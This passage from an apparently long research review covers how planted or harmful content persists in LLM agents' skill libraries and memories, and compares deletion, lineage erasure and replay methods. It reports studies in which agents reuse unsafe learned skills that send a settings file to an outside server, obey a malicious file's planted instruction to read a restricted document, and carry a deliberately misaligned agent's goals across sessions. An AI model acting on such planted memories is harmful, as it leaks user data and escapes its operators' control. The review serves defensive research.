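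Another possible cause is the size of the skill library. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) expanded small sets of skills known to help into a library of 202. Performance fell by up to 21%, a drop that could occur even if none of the added skills derived from a defective one. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, attributes 14 points of a pooled drop of 21 percentage points to changes in which skills the agents selected, and 7 to the extra material in context. It cautions that the experiment used only cases where the original skills had helped, so it doesn't measure the typical effect of a large library.

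Most research on library size concerns the selection problem. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents with larger libraries loaded fewer of the skills they needed, and hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely fixed this. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports a drop when a library grows from one skill to ten, but little further change up to 30. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) attributes stalled performance to libraries that grow without anyone retiring unhelpful skills.

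In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the agent had every skill in its context, so it could not fail to load the right one. Only the second effect in the review applies directly, and it is estimated at 7 points, with an interval from −13 to 25, so the size of the skill pool is a plausible but unproven rival explanation. It cannot be the full explanation, because performance rose while the pool grew from 35 skills to 105.

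One of Shang and colleagues' comparisons also suggests that skills can crowd or conflict with one another even when each has passed checks on its own. When they admitted only skills that passed three individual checks, the agent ended with 58 skills and solved 64% of tasks. When they also required each skill to improve the set as a whole, it ended with 37 skills and solved 72%.

A lineage clean-up removes more skills than a source-only one, so any extra improvement could come from the smaller pool rather than from removing descendants. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to remove the same number of randomly chosen skills and compare the scores. If random removal recovered nearly as much, the improvement would have little to do with the skills' ancestry.

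A simpler objection to the word "irreversible" is that a system that had saved the round 3 pool could reload it and return to about 62%. This would recover more than either clean-up did, though it would lose anything useful from rounds 4 and 5 and keep early mistakes, possibly including the Git skill. The experiment supports the narrower claim that removing a few skills known to be harmful from a large pool may help very little.

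It also differs from the planted-content studies in what it measures. The shares in the table's last column describe lost performance rather than a particular unwanted behaviour, although they resemble residual influence. They are measured relative to the same agent two rounds earlier, when it had a smaller pool, not to an agent that never had the defective skills.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

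Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured harmful behaviour directly and followed unsafe skills from the task that produced them to a later task. In one example, an agent sets up Git for a user and saves the procedure, which includes sending a local settings file to an outside server. Many tasks later, a user asks only for the standard set-up. The agent follows the saved procedure and sends the file again.

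Their benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Three blocks of three harmful tasks alternate with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after every block. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session. Each task starts with a fresh conversation and an empty workspace, and only the skill library carries over. The final session therefore resembles one in which someone has deleted every task record but kept the skills.

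The researchers combined four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five methods for writing skills, and also tested the method built into Hermes. All 21 combinations ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

| Stage | Combinations where it happened |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote an unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| It retrieved one in the new session | 19 of 21 |
| It caused harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

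The last figure was 14 with a second judge from a different company. These counts don't distinguish rare harm from frequent harm. In one of the 15 combinations, the agent caused harm in one of 75 tasks, as often as the same agent without learned skills. With the *EvoSkill* method, all four agents caused harm in 25–31% of new-session tasks. SkillOpt, another method, also produced unsafe skills, but they led to no harm in the new session on any agent.

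A control experiment shows that most of this harm came from the harmful tasks. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as much useful work as before. This study therefore has something close to a clean group, unlike SkillJack. But it has no group that kept its task records along with its skills, so it cannot show how much discarding the records reduced the harmful tasks' influence.

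In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, most of the increase came from the first three harmful tasks. The average rate rose from 16% with no harmful tasks to 35% after three and 41% after nine. These levels are hard to reconcile with the main test, in which one of the two combinations had a rate of 16% after all nine, so the steep early rise is probably more informative than the percentages themselves.

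When the harmful tasks came first, agents caused harm in 41% of the harmless learning tasks, compared with 20% when the harmful tasks came last. An unsafe skill written late had fewer chances to cause harm during learning. The rate of harm in the new session that followed was similar in both cases.

The benchmark's learning signal may make the problem look worse than it would be in many products. SkillsVote and SkillOpt learn from success, and the benchmark counted a completed harmful request as a success. EvoSkill learns from failure, so it treated an agent's refusal of a harmful request as a failure to correct. A product whose feedback rewarded refusals would probably write fewer unsafe skills, but one that only checked whether the agent did what the user asked would produce much the same signal as the benchmark.

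Mao and colleagues also tried removing unsafe steps when a skill is written and retiring skills after harmful use. Averaged over two methods on OpenClaw, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of useful work completed fell from 53% to 41%. A more careful version, which first tested repaired skills on harmless tasks, had 5.3% harm and 52% useful work. The same controls guided only by usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised useful work to 72%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from general upkeep of the skill library rather than from recognising danger.

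### The same experience as a record and as a skill

These experiments do not show whether turning experience into a skill changes its effect or merely preserves it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms directly in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, without planting any content. Their skills came from successful harmless tasks and contained no harmful instructions, but they then gave the agent harmful requests.

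For each request, the researchers retrieved the relevant skills and gave the agent either those skills or the original task records they were learned from. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, even if it did not complete the harmful request. The three benchmarks cover household tasks in a simulated home (SafeAgentBench), online tools (AgentHarm) and long computer tasks (LPS-Bench).

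| Benchmark | Requests | No skills | Original records | Distilled skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 150 | 71.3% | 70.7% | 86.7% |
| AgentHarm | 101 | 22.8% | 24.8% | 30.7% |
| LPS-Bench | 65 | 53.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |

Distilled skills produced more unsafe runs than their source records on all three benchmarks, by 16.0, 5.9 and 6.2 percentage points. On SafeAgentBench, the records had essentially no effect on the rate of unsafe runs, which rose only with the skills.

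The first difference amounts to 24 requests, but the other two amount to only six and four. All these figures come from one model, Qwen3-30B. Adding skills also made the other four models in the study less safe on every benchmark, but the researchers did not compare skills with records for those models.

The steps in a skill seem to matter most. When the researchers removed the procedure and left the description, unsafe runs fell to 67.3%, 16.8% and 58.5%. Removing the description instead had mixed effects. Distillation also changes the length, structure and wording of a record, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these changes. One possible reading is that a record describes what an agent once did for somebody else, while a skill contains instructions for the current agent.

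In SkillJack, by contrast, the planted record triggered the behaviour in 17 tasks and the derived skills in only 10. The results may differ because of how the text reached the agent. In SkillJack, the record was always in the context, while a router had to pick the right skill from a library. Zhang, Shen and colleagues retrieved the same experience in both conditions and changed only its form. A skill may reach the agent less often than a record placed directly in its context, but have more effect when it does. In *OEP*, planted cases also did more harm after the agent had condensed them into a lesson.

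## Seeded values and what remains after a reversal

A value, such as preferring speed to caution, can affect almost any decision an agent makes, whereas a skill applies to one kind of task. Some agents get their values from a self-description, a short text about their character that is included in every prompt. If someone edits this text, an administrator can restore the original in seconds. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) argues that this may not return the agent's behaviour to normal, an effect Tallam calls a ratchet. The agent will already have written memories under the edited description, and these could continue to influence its behaviour.

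### Speed over caution

In the first of two experiments, Tallam replaced an agent's self-description, which called for careful, thorough answers, with one that called for short, decisive ones. The agent, which ran on gpt-4.1-mini, then received messages from a user who praised speed, and it decided whether to store them. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model, gpt-4.1, scored how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7.

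The average score was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 under the edited one with memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. Tallam's hysteresis ratio has the same form as residual influence, with scores in place of rates (hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as its current settings):

$$H = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

However, the user asked for speed in the messages themselves. In one, the user asked the agent to remember that momentum matters more to the team than completeness. Tallam did not test an agent that never had the edited description, which would have had the same reason to be brisk. The 0.68 therefore suggests that stored preferences can outweigh a self-description, but it doesn't show that the edit still affected the agent after it was removed.

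### Fifty neutral memories

The second experiment, a pilot with gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, used memories that expressed no preference. The memories were 50 short questions and answers about software, which Tallam had prepared in advance. There were four groups: the original description alone (the control), the edited description alone, the edited description with the memories, and the restored description with the memories. In each group, each model answered ten security dilemmas three times, giving 240 answers.

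Tallam measured drift in two ways, both comparing an answer with the control's answer to the same task in the same repetition. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Embedding drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, so it is near 0 when the texts have similar meanings.

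With $d$ for drift, the main ratio is

$$H_{\text{obj}} = \text{average of } \frac{d_{\text{restored}}}{d_{\text{edited + memories}}}$$

over the 30 combinations of task and repetition. It is 0 if the restored agent gives exactly the control's answers, and 1 if its answers are as far from the control's as those of the edited agent with memories. A second ratio divides the average drift after restoration by the average drift from the edit alone:

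$$R_{\text{aux}} = \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{restored}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{edited only}}}$$

| Model and measure | Edited only | Edited, with memories | Restored, with memories | $H_{\text{obj}}$ | $R_{\text{aux}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, edit distance | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 0.917 | 0.981 |
| gpt-4o-mini, embedding drift | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.784 | 0.974 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, edit distance | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.954 | 0.980 |
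| Claude Haiku 4.5, embedding drift | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.796 | 1.115 |

Tallam decided beforehand that the pilot would justify a larger study if the 95% interval for $H_{\text{obj}}$ lay above 0.30 in both models. The intervals were above 0.30 on both measures, and the lowest limit was 0.72. But Tallam cautions that the pilot cannot establish memory as the cause, because any change to the prompt might alter the answers this much.

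### Why the memories probably carried nothing

The edit alone produced most of the divergence. Adding the memories raised edit distance only from 0.774 to 0.829 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.732 to 0.754 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Embedding drift increased proportionally more, but the edit alone still produced 78% of the combined drift for gpt-4o-mini and 71% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The contents of the memory are a stronger reason for doubt. Neither model wrote any of the 50 items, and none of the items expressed the edited values. After the restoration, the prompt therefore contained the original description and 50 neutral questions and answers, just as it would have if the description had never been edited. Tallam leaves open whether the memories carried the change forward, but this design seems to give them no way to do so.

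The restored agents probably differed from the control because they imitated the brevity of their memories. The control answers from gpt-4o-mini averaged 1,580 characters, compared with 508 under the edited description alone and 575 after the restoration. Turning a 575-character text into a 1,580-character one takes at least 1,005 insertions, which gives an edit distance of at least 0.64, so length alone could account for most of the 0.759. Tallam notes this problem and therefore gives more weight to embedding drift.

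The edit shortened Claude Haiku 4.5's answers only from 1,726 to 1,530 characters on average, but the edit distance was 0.732. Most of that distance must come from different wording, and some of it may be ordinary variation between two answers to the same prompt. The pilot did not measure this variation, because Tallam compared each control answer only with itself, which set the control's drift to zero.

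No group combined the restored description with an empty memory. Tallam plans to add one in a study of 2,700 answers, but notes that the group's prompt would be identical to the control's, so it should show almost no drift. Another planned group, with irrelevant text of the same length as the memories, will be more useful. A real test of the ratchet would also need agents that write their own memories, some under the edited description and some under the original.

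### Why text distance is a weak measure of values

The distance between two answers does not reliably measure how much their advice differs. "Install the patch now" and "Do not install the patch now" differ by a few characters and share a topic, but they recommend opposite actions. Two equally cautious answers may have hardly a sentence in common. Distance also has no direction, so an answer more cautious than the control's counts the same as a more reckless one.

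Normal-looking conversation isn't reliable evidence either. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Whenever a session resumed, a software fault dropped Paul's self-description from the system instructions but kept the conversation history. In experiments that reproduced this fault, a user's correction sometimes got the agent talking normally again. When Fraile Navarro then asked 18 such agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description.

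The same study also contains a counterexample to the ratchet. Restoring the self-description brought Paul back in all ten sessions of one test, and in all five of another where the description disappeared and returned within a single conversation. But the history in these sessions was mostly Paul's own, so it did not pull the agent towards a rival set of values as Tallam's first set of memories did.

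A better test of values is to observe what the agent does. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs by the tool the agent chose, the details it entered and the order of its steps, ignoring differences in formatting. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines the settings that agents chose for professional tasks after reading memories about a user's private life. In one example, a memory that the user skims novels led an agent to run only a quick check before merging a large product catalogue.

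Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such memories shifted 38–83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories of similar length and style. The neutral memories give an estimate of how much any added text changes the outcome, which Tallam's pilot lacked. The researchers did not delete the memories and test again.

### Correcting a preference in an agent's notes

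Of the studies of planted preferences, *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of removal. In each of its 1,600 tasks, a user expresses a questionable preference or opinion during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erase the chat and ask three neutral questions in a new session, where only the agent's notes remain. In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right. The agent saves this and later advises a client with a cluttered room to catalogue every item.

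Across 16 models and two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, the later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second figure is high because an agent can take the same side without seeing the claim. The agents chose what to save, so part of the gap may reflect which claims they found convincing. The gap narrowed to 28 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task, and to 25 points within the same combination of model and program. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had.

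The researchers tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. In two further turns, the user asked the agent to correct or delete the saved note.

| Result with MiniMax-M3 | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answers relied on the claim, no correction | 35.3% | 36.5% |
| Answers relied on the claim, after two requests | 29.9% | 30.9% |
| Answers relied on the claim, runs that never saved it | 30.0% | 32.6% |
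| Saved claims still in the notes after two requests | 75.2% | 76.5% |

Reliance fell to the level of runs that had saved nothing, even though about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. The agent may have added a correction beside the claim. If so, the correction worked without the claim being deleted. *HabitusMem (2026)* gives a reason this can work. An agent that keeps a preference and marks it as retracted can recognise later paraphrases by comparing them with the original, which it couldn't do if it had deleted the preference.

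There was little influence to remove in this test because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only about 23% of runs. Averaged over all runs, the excess was 5.3 points with Hermes and 3.9 with OpenClaw. On questions in the same domain, taking the claim back only in conversation lowered reliance by about 3 points, while editing the note lowered it by about 6.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that goals written by a deliberately misaligned agent could persist through 100 unrelated sessions. Later sessions could not delete entries, so this is evidence that the entries themselves persist. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists residual influence as untested for memory systems with editable entries.

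### An experiment with five groups

A proper test would plant a value in an agent that writes its own memories, let the agent work for a while, and then compare several clean-up methods. For example, the value could be "act first, check later" and the agent could handle office and IT requests.

| Group | Treatment | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Never seeded | a harmless entry of the same length replaces the value | how often the behaviour occurs anyway |
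| Seeded and kept | no deletion | the value's full effect |
| Source-only deletion | only the source entry goes | influence through other entries |
| Lineage deletion | the source and all recorded descendants go, or the model rewrites them | influence that the lineage record missed |
| Full rebuild | the model writes all derived entries again from clean records | influence that even a fresh start leaves |

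The harmless entry is a placebo, used to separate the effect of the value from the effect of having one more memory. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which tests how memories about users affect an agent's choice of sources, uses the fact that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk.

The last group needs a strict definition of a clean record, because even truthful records of actions influenced by the seeded value can carry it. A record should count as clean only if it comes from a session whose context contained neither the source entry nor anything derived from it. This rule excludes some useful history, so the researchers should also test whether the rebuilt agent still does its ordinary work well.

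The four seeded groups can share the history of a single agent. That agent receives the value in session 5 and works until session 30, when the researchers make four copies of its memory and treat each copy differently. An otherwise identical agent that never receives the value handles the same requests. All five then complete another 20 sessions, which gives any remaining influence time to spread or fade.

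The final tests should run on read-only copies of each memory, so that one test cannot affect the next. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of memories that build up during normal work. They also showed that comparing an agent's earlier and later behavior is a poor way to measure the effect of memory. When an agent worked through old emails from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated with or without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

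Each test would make the agent choose between speed and caution, and a program would determine the result from the agent's action. For example, the agent could install a software patch everywhere, try it on one machine or ask for more data. Some tests should cover areas that never appeared in the memory, since a value may carry over to them where a fact would not. Acting at once should be the right choice in a few tests, so that a clean-up that made the agent too cautious to act would not look like a success.

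The researchers should also run all five groups with consolidation on and off. With it off, the agent stores only session records, so any influence that remains after a source-only deletion must come from copies of the text or records of actions it influenced. With it on, the influence can also persist through summaries and reflections. The difference could be large. An earlier version of *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that, on science questions, three memory systems made agents two to four times as likely to side with a user's mistaken belief as raw chat history did.

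### How many test sessions it would take

Suppose the hasty action occurs in 10% of sessions in the never-seeded group, 50% when the value stays, and 20% after source-only deletion. Residual influence is then 10/40, or 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} = 196$$

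independent test sessions. But ten tests of the same memory are not independent, because an agent that acts hastily in one is more likely to do so in the others. The standard correction multiplies $n$ by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tests per memory and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Tallam used 0.17 as a cautious value for $\rho$ when planning the larger study. It describes a different kind of outcome, so here it is only a placeholder. With ten tests per memory, the factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.17 = 2.53$, and 196 sessions become 496.

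Fifty separate histories with ten tests each would give 500 sessions per group. Testing five groups, each with consolidation on and off, would take 5,000 sessions per model. If we treat the groups as independent, the 95% interval around a residual influence of 0.25 would run from about 0.08 to 0.42. Because that interval excludes zero, it would show that some influence remained, but it would be too wide to distinguish a residual influence of a tenth from one of a third.

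Part of the original effect could remain after lineage deletion even if the test found no significant difference. If the lineage deletion group also acted hastily in 10% of sessions, the interval around its difference from the never-seeded group would still extend to about 6 percentage points, which is 15% of the original effect.

The effect of consolidation would be harder to measure. If the excess after source-only deletion were 10 points with consolidation and 5 without, detecting that difference would take about 3,700 sessions per group under the same assumptions. Sharing histories between the groups should reduce that number, but only a pilot could show by how much.

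### Seeded effects and natural drift

An experimenter who plants a value chooses clear wording, makes sure the agent stores it, and tests the agent where the value matters. Values an agent picks up during ordinary work will usually be vaguer, and many agents may never pick them up. The seeded effect is therefore an upper-bound estimate of susceptibility, which is how much a value could change behaviour if it got into memory in a strong form. If seeding raised the rate of hasty actions by 40 percentage points, and one agent in 20 developed an equally strong value on its own, the average rate would rise by only 2 percentage points.

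Results from Dabas and colleagues suggest how much careful seeding can inflate an effect. They had a model repeatedly revise the memories to maximize the shift in a particular scenario. When they moved the finished memories to other scenarios that tested the same trait, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

Tests without seeding can overstate natural drift as well. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that updated their own instructions, memory handling or skills after ordinary tasks later caused safety failures, while matched agents without updates avoided them. But the researchers searched for tasks that would produce such failures, so the results show that the failures can happen but don't measure how often.

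The upper bound holds only if the planted value is at least as persuasive as one that develops naturally, which may not be the case. An agent can decline to save a planted note, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did with false statements about agent tasks in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. A value that developed from the agent's own successful work would be written in the agent's own words and supported by real episodes.

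A short experiment can also miss slow changes. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, *Your Agent May Misevolve (2025)* reports that an agent's safety was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. A seeding test that ended after 50 sessions could not rule out a change like that. A test with a single planted entry also could not rule out a large combined effect from hundreds of weak entries that all push the agent in the same direction.

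Finally, residual influence is the share of an effect that remains after deletion, so a bound on the effect's size doesn't bound its residual influence. A planted value might raise hasty actions by 40 points and leave 10 after deletion, a residual influence of 0.25. A natural value might raise them by only 8 points but leave 6, a residual influence of 0.75, because it formed from many separate sessions and no single source entry held most of it.

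## Finding and removing the descendants of a planted memory

Lineage deletion worked perfectly in *AfterDeleteBench* because a program had recorded every source of every summary. Most agents keep no such record. Ameur and colleagues built Linera, a memory store that records each entry's sources as the model writes and erases an entry's descendants without searching for them.

### One key for a whole lineage

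Linera encrypts every entry with a key of its own. For an entry $o$ with parents $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the key is

$$k_o = H(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, F(S, o))$$

Here $S$ is a master secret, $F(S, o)$ is a number that the store calculates from $S$ for this entry, and $H$ scrambles all the inputs into one key. An entry without parents, such as a user's message, has the key $F(S, o)$.

To forget a message, Linera alters the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's number but still produces all the others. In the office example, nobody could then calculate the key for A, the planted preference, so nobody could calculate the keys for B, C or D either. If the store had recorded the whole chain, all four entries would become unreadable at once, including any copies in backups. Each derived entry also has its own number, so an administrator can erase a false reflection and its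 descendants but keep the messages it was derived from.

The researchers tested Linera with both the broad rule for parents (everything in the context) and the narrow one (the three most similar items). In their LoCoMo run, they deleted the 35 messages containing planted secrets and gave a simulated attacker every file and all current keys. A secret counted as leaked if the attacker could read it, identify it from its embedding, or find a derived memory that mentioned its topic.

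| Method | Secrets leaked (of 35) | Derived memories erased (of 967) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 0 |
| A separate key for each entry | 22 | 0 |
| Linera, narrow rule | 3 | 21 |
| Linera, broad rule | 0 | 491 |

Ordinary deletion leaked everything because the database file still contained the deleted text. Separate keys solved that problem, but 22 secrets still leaked through memories the model had written. When a larger model wrote the memories and the test used all ten LoCoMo conversations, 67 of 71 secrets leaked with separate keys, 13 with the narrow rule and none with the broad rule.

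### What Mem0 keeps after a deletion

Ameur and colleagues also ran Mem0 2.2.1 on six user messages that contained three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for each secret's topic and deleted all three memories that matched. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret.

All three secrets were still in Mem0's files. The researchers read the code and found that the delete function copies the deleted memory's text into a history table. In a longer run of 60 messages, they deleted 20 memories and then found six secrets in the history file.

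This finding concerns privacy more directly than behaviour, because the researchers did not show an agent acting on text from the history table. However, a restore function or a later feature could bring planted text back. Mem0's extraction step also reads the last ten messages, so a planted message could still be in the model's context shortly after someone deletes the memory extracted from it.

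With Linera attached to Mem0, the attacker found no secrets, but only 1 of the 11 memories survived, and only 3 of 130 survived in the longer run. Under the broad rule, each forgotten message was a parent of every memory that Mem0 wrote while that message was among the ten most recent messages, and those memories then became parents of others.

### Too many parents or too few

Neither way of choosing parents is satisfactory, as an invented example shows. Suppose the office agent consolidates three entries at once: A (the planted supplier preference), E (the date of the fire inspection) and F (the summary about the coffee machine). The model writes three new entries and cites its sources, as the model in Generative Agents does for reflections.

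| New entry | Cites | Actual influence of A | If everything in context is a parent | If only cited entries are parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office prefers this supplier | A | strong | deleted | deleted |
| The fire inspection is on 12 March | E | none | deleted | kept |
| Replace the coffee machine through the usual supplier | F | A shaped the advice | deleted | kept |

If the cleanup treats everything in the context as a source of a new memory, it deletes a harmless inspection date and would also delete any later summary written with that date in context. If it counts only cited sources, it keeps purchasing advice that the planted preference shaped.

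How far it spreads depends on how many messages stand behind each memory. If a memory traces back to $f$ messages and the user deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

$$(1 - p)^f$$

A memory derived from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving the deletion of 1% of messages. The chance falls to 19% for a memory derived from 167 messages, the average in the main LoCoMo run. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 75% of the derived memories.

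Ameur and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage. One is to have the model rewrite the lost memories from what survives. With the larger model, deleting 1% of messages lowered the score on questions about the remaining conversation from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. Having the model rewrite its memories of 169 sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9.

The other remedy is to have the model write new memories from four messages at a time without seeing earlier ones. Deleting 1% of messages then erased only 3.8% of derived memories, and the agent answered questions better even before any deletion. Writing this way avoids long lineages, but a model that never reads its earlier memories cannot build reflections on reflections or merge old facts with new ones, which is much of the purpose of consolidation.

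Even the broad rule can miss descendants that result from an agent's actions, because its proof assumes that incoming messages and tool results are independent of one another. If the agent followed a planted preference and ordered from the planted supplier, the order confirmation would enter memory as a new tool result with no parents. The agent could still read the confirmation after the preference was deleted.

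### Limiting what the model reads

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) applies the same principle to chat histories. Before each reply, its system, DeLLM, selects at most five past messages that resemble the user's new one, gives the model only those from the history, and records them as the reply's parents.

In one example, a user mentions living in Paris in message 1, and the model acknowledges it in message 2. A search for the statement finds only these two messages, but a reader could also infer the city from replies 4 and 8. DeLLM deletes messages 1, 2, 4 and 8 because the model had message 1 in its context when it wrote the three replies. It keeps reply 6, which the model wrote without message 1. If the context had always included the latest exchange, as it does in most chatbots, every reply would depend on the one before, and DeLLM would also delete everything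 after message 1.

Ohrimenko tested this with 100 invented people, each described by ten facts, and asked for one fact per person to be forgotten. The table shows how often gpt-4.1-nano still correctly answered a question about the fact that was supposed to be forgotten.

| System | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history, request made in the chat | 100% | 96% |
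| DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% |
| No memory at all | 1% | 1% |

If we treat the model without memory as the clean group, 96% of recall remained with the full history and about 1.5% with DeLLM. DeLLM still answered every question about the facts the users wanted to keep. In a smaller test with 20 people, a similarity search had to delete so many messages to reduce recall as much as DeLLM did that accuracy on the facts to be kept fell to 25.8%.

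DeLLM loses some accuracy by reading less. On a set of longer conversations between people, it answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for the same model with the full history. DeLLM also doesn't track links between the user's own messages, so a remark about running beside the Seine would survive the deletion of "I live in Paris". Ohrimenko proposes recording each summary's sources and rewriting the summary after a deletion, but did not test this. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the reliability of this kind of repair as an open question.

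### Replaying a session without the record

Deleting stored entries does not change a session that is already running. The agent's context may still contain a summary and a plan that reflect the planted text. The model also caches intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text again, and it computed some of them while reading the planted text.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, deal with all of these together. Their method returns the session to the point just before the unwanted text arrived, then replays the rest without that text. If the text arrived at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, the replay takes

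$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps. For text that arrived at step 31 of 40, that is 10 steps instead of the 40 needed for a complete restart. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, no exact method that works by reusing saved states and running further steps can need fewer.

Their most informative test measures the agent's behaviour. A user rules out one of two nearly equivalent providers and later revokes that preference, and the researchers then ask the agent to choose a provider. They tested 30 preferences and presented the options in both orders. The clean rate is 32%, which is how often an agent that never saw the preference avoided the excluded provider.

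| What the researchers did | Agent avoided the excluded provider | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1 |
| Deleted the stored memory record | 100% | 1 |
| Told the agent to forget | 100% | 1 |
| Removed the original text from the context but kept the summary and plan | 80% | 0.71 |
| Replayed the session without the text | 32% | 0 |

The fourth row is a source-only deletion with all three rates needed to calculate residual influence, which is $(80 - 32) / (100 - 32) = 0.71$. About 70% of the preference's effect came through text the model had written itself. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, because there were only 30 preferences. The agent never stated the revoked reason in any condition, so a search of its answers would have found nothing wrong.

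The second row makes memory deletion look less effective than it is. The session had already loaded the record, so deleting the stored copy could not affect that session. In a new session, the result would depend on what the agent had saved in the meantime.

In a separate comparison, the researchers removed the unwanted text and everything derived from it but replayed nothing. The agent no longer revealed the text, but its tool calls differed from those of an agent that had never seen it, because its summary and plan were missing. Removing descendants therefore does not by itself restore the agent. Missing material might also explain part of the loss that remained after the lineage clean-up in the Terminal-Bench skill experiment, where the researchers removed skills without rewriting them.

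Cutting only the unwanted text out of the cache did not work either. The agent still leaked that text in up to 93% of cases, because the model had processed the surrounding text while the unwanted text was still in its context.

Replay needed 133 tokens of new computation on average, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. The practical saving is smaller, because an ordinary restart reuses the unaffected part of the cache and needed only 202. The saving also depends on the set-up, in which half of the later turns were unrelated to the unwanted text and the system knew which ones. Replay cannot undo a purchase the agent has already made. It also keeps the user's later messages unchanged, even if the user would have written something else to an agent that had never seen the unwanted text.

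Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* applies a similar repair to memories that last between sessions. In one scenario, a malicious file tells a travel assistant to look in a restricted document whenever someone asks about reimbursements. The agent saves this instruction as a note on how to work, and also saves a harmless fact about a contractor's meal allowance. The repair removes four derived entries and reruns two memory updates without the malicious input.

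Uyar ran this scenario and a second one three times each, with and without the repair, on a 14-billion-parameter open model. The attack succeeded in all six runs without the repair and in none of the six with it, and the repaired agents still remembered the harmless facts. Six runs are very few, though, and a repair that failed 40% of the time would still succeed in all six about 5% of the time.

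In a larger scripted simulation, deleting descendants without rebuilding anything stopped the attack but lost all the harmless information that the test asked about. Rerunning the updates kept 75% of that information and needed 9 extra model calls, compared with 17 for restoring an old checkpoint and redoing everything since. With a rolling summary like MemGPT's, however, the system could not safely repair individual updates, so it always went back to the checkpoint.

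### When nobody knows which entry was planted

The methods so far start from an entry that has already been identified. PurgeBench, a benchmark described in *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), tests clean-up procedures that must identify which entries to remove. It plants 30 entries in a memory store and divides them into five classes: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. An entangled entry is an instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source.

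The score, called recovery completeness, combines the share of planted entries removed, the share of useful memory kept, and how well the store resists the planted content coming back:

$$\text{RC} = \text{HarmonicMean}(\text{eradication}, \text{utility kept}) \times \text{resistance to re-emergence}$$

For a hypothetical clean-up that removes 24 of the 30 entries (0.80), keeps 95% of the useful memory and scores 0.90 for resistance, the calculation is

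$$\text{RC} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 + 0.95} \times 0.90 = 0.87 \times 0.90 = 0.78$$

A harmonic mean is zero if either number is zero. Wiping the whole store therefore scores 0, and so does leaving it alone.

Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest of the seven procedures, at 0.64. It removed all the classes except the entangled entries. A set of content detectors from OWASP, a software security non-profit, scored only 0.036. The detectors look for typical injection commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries read like plausible facts.

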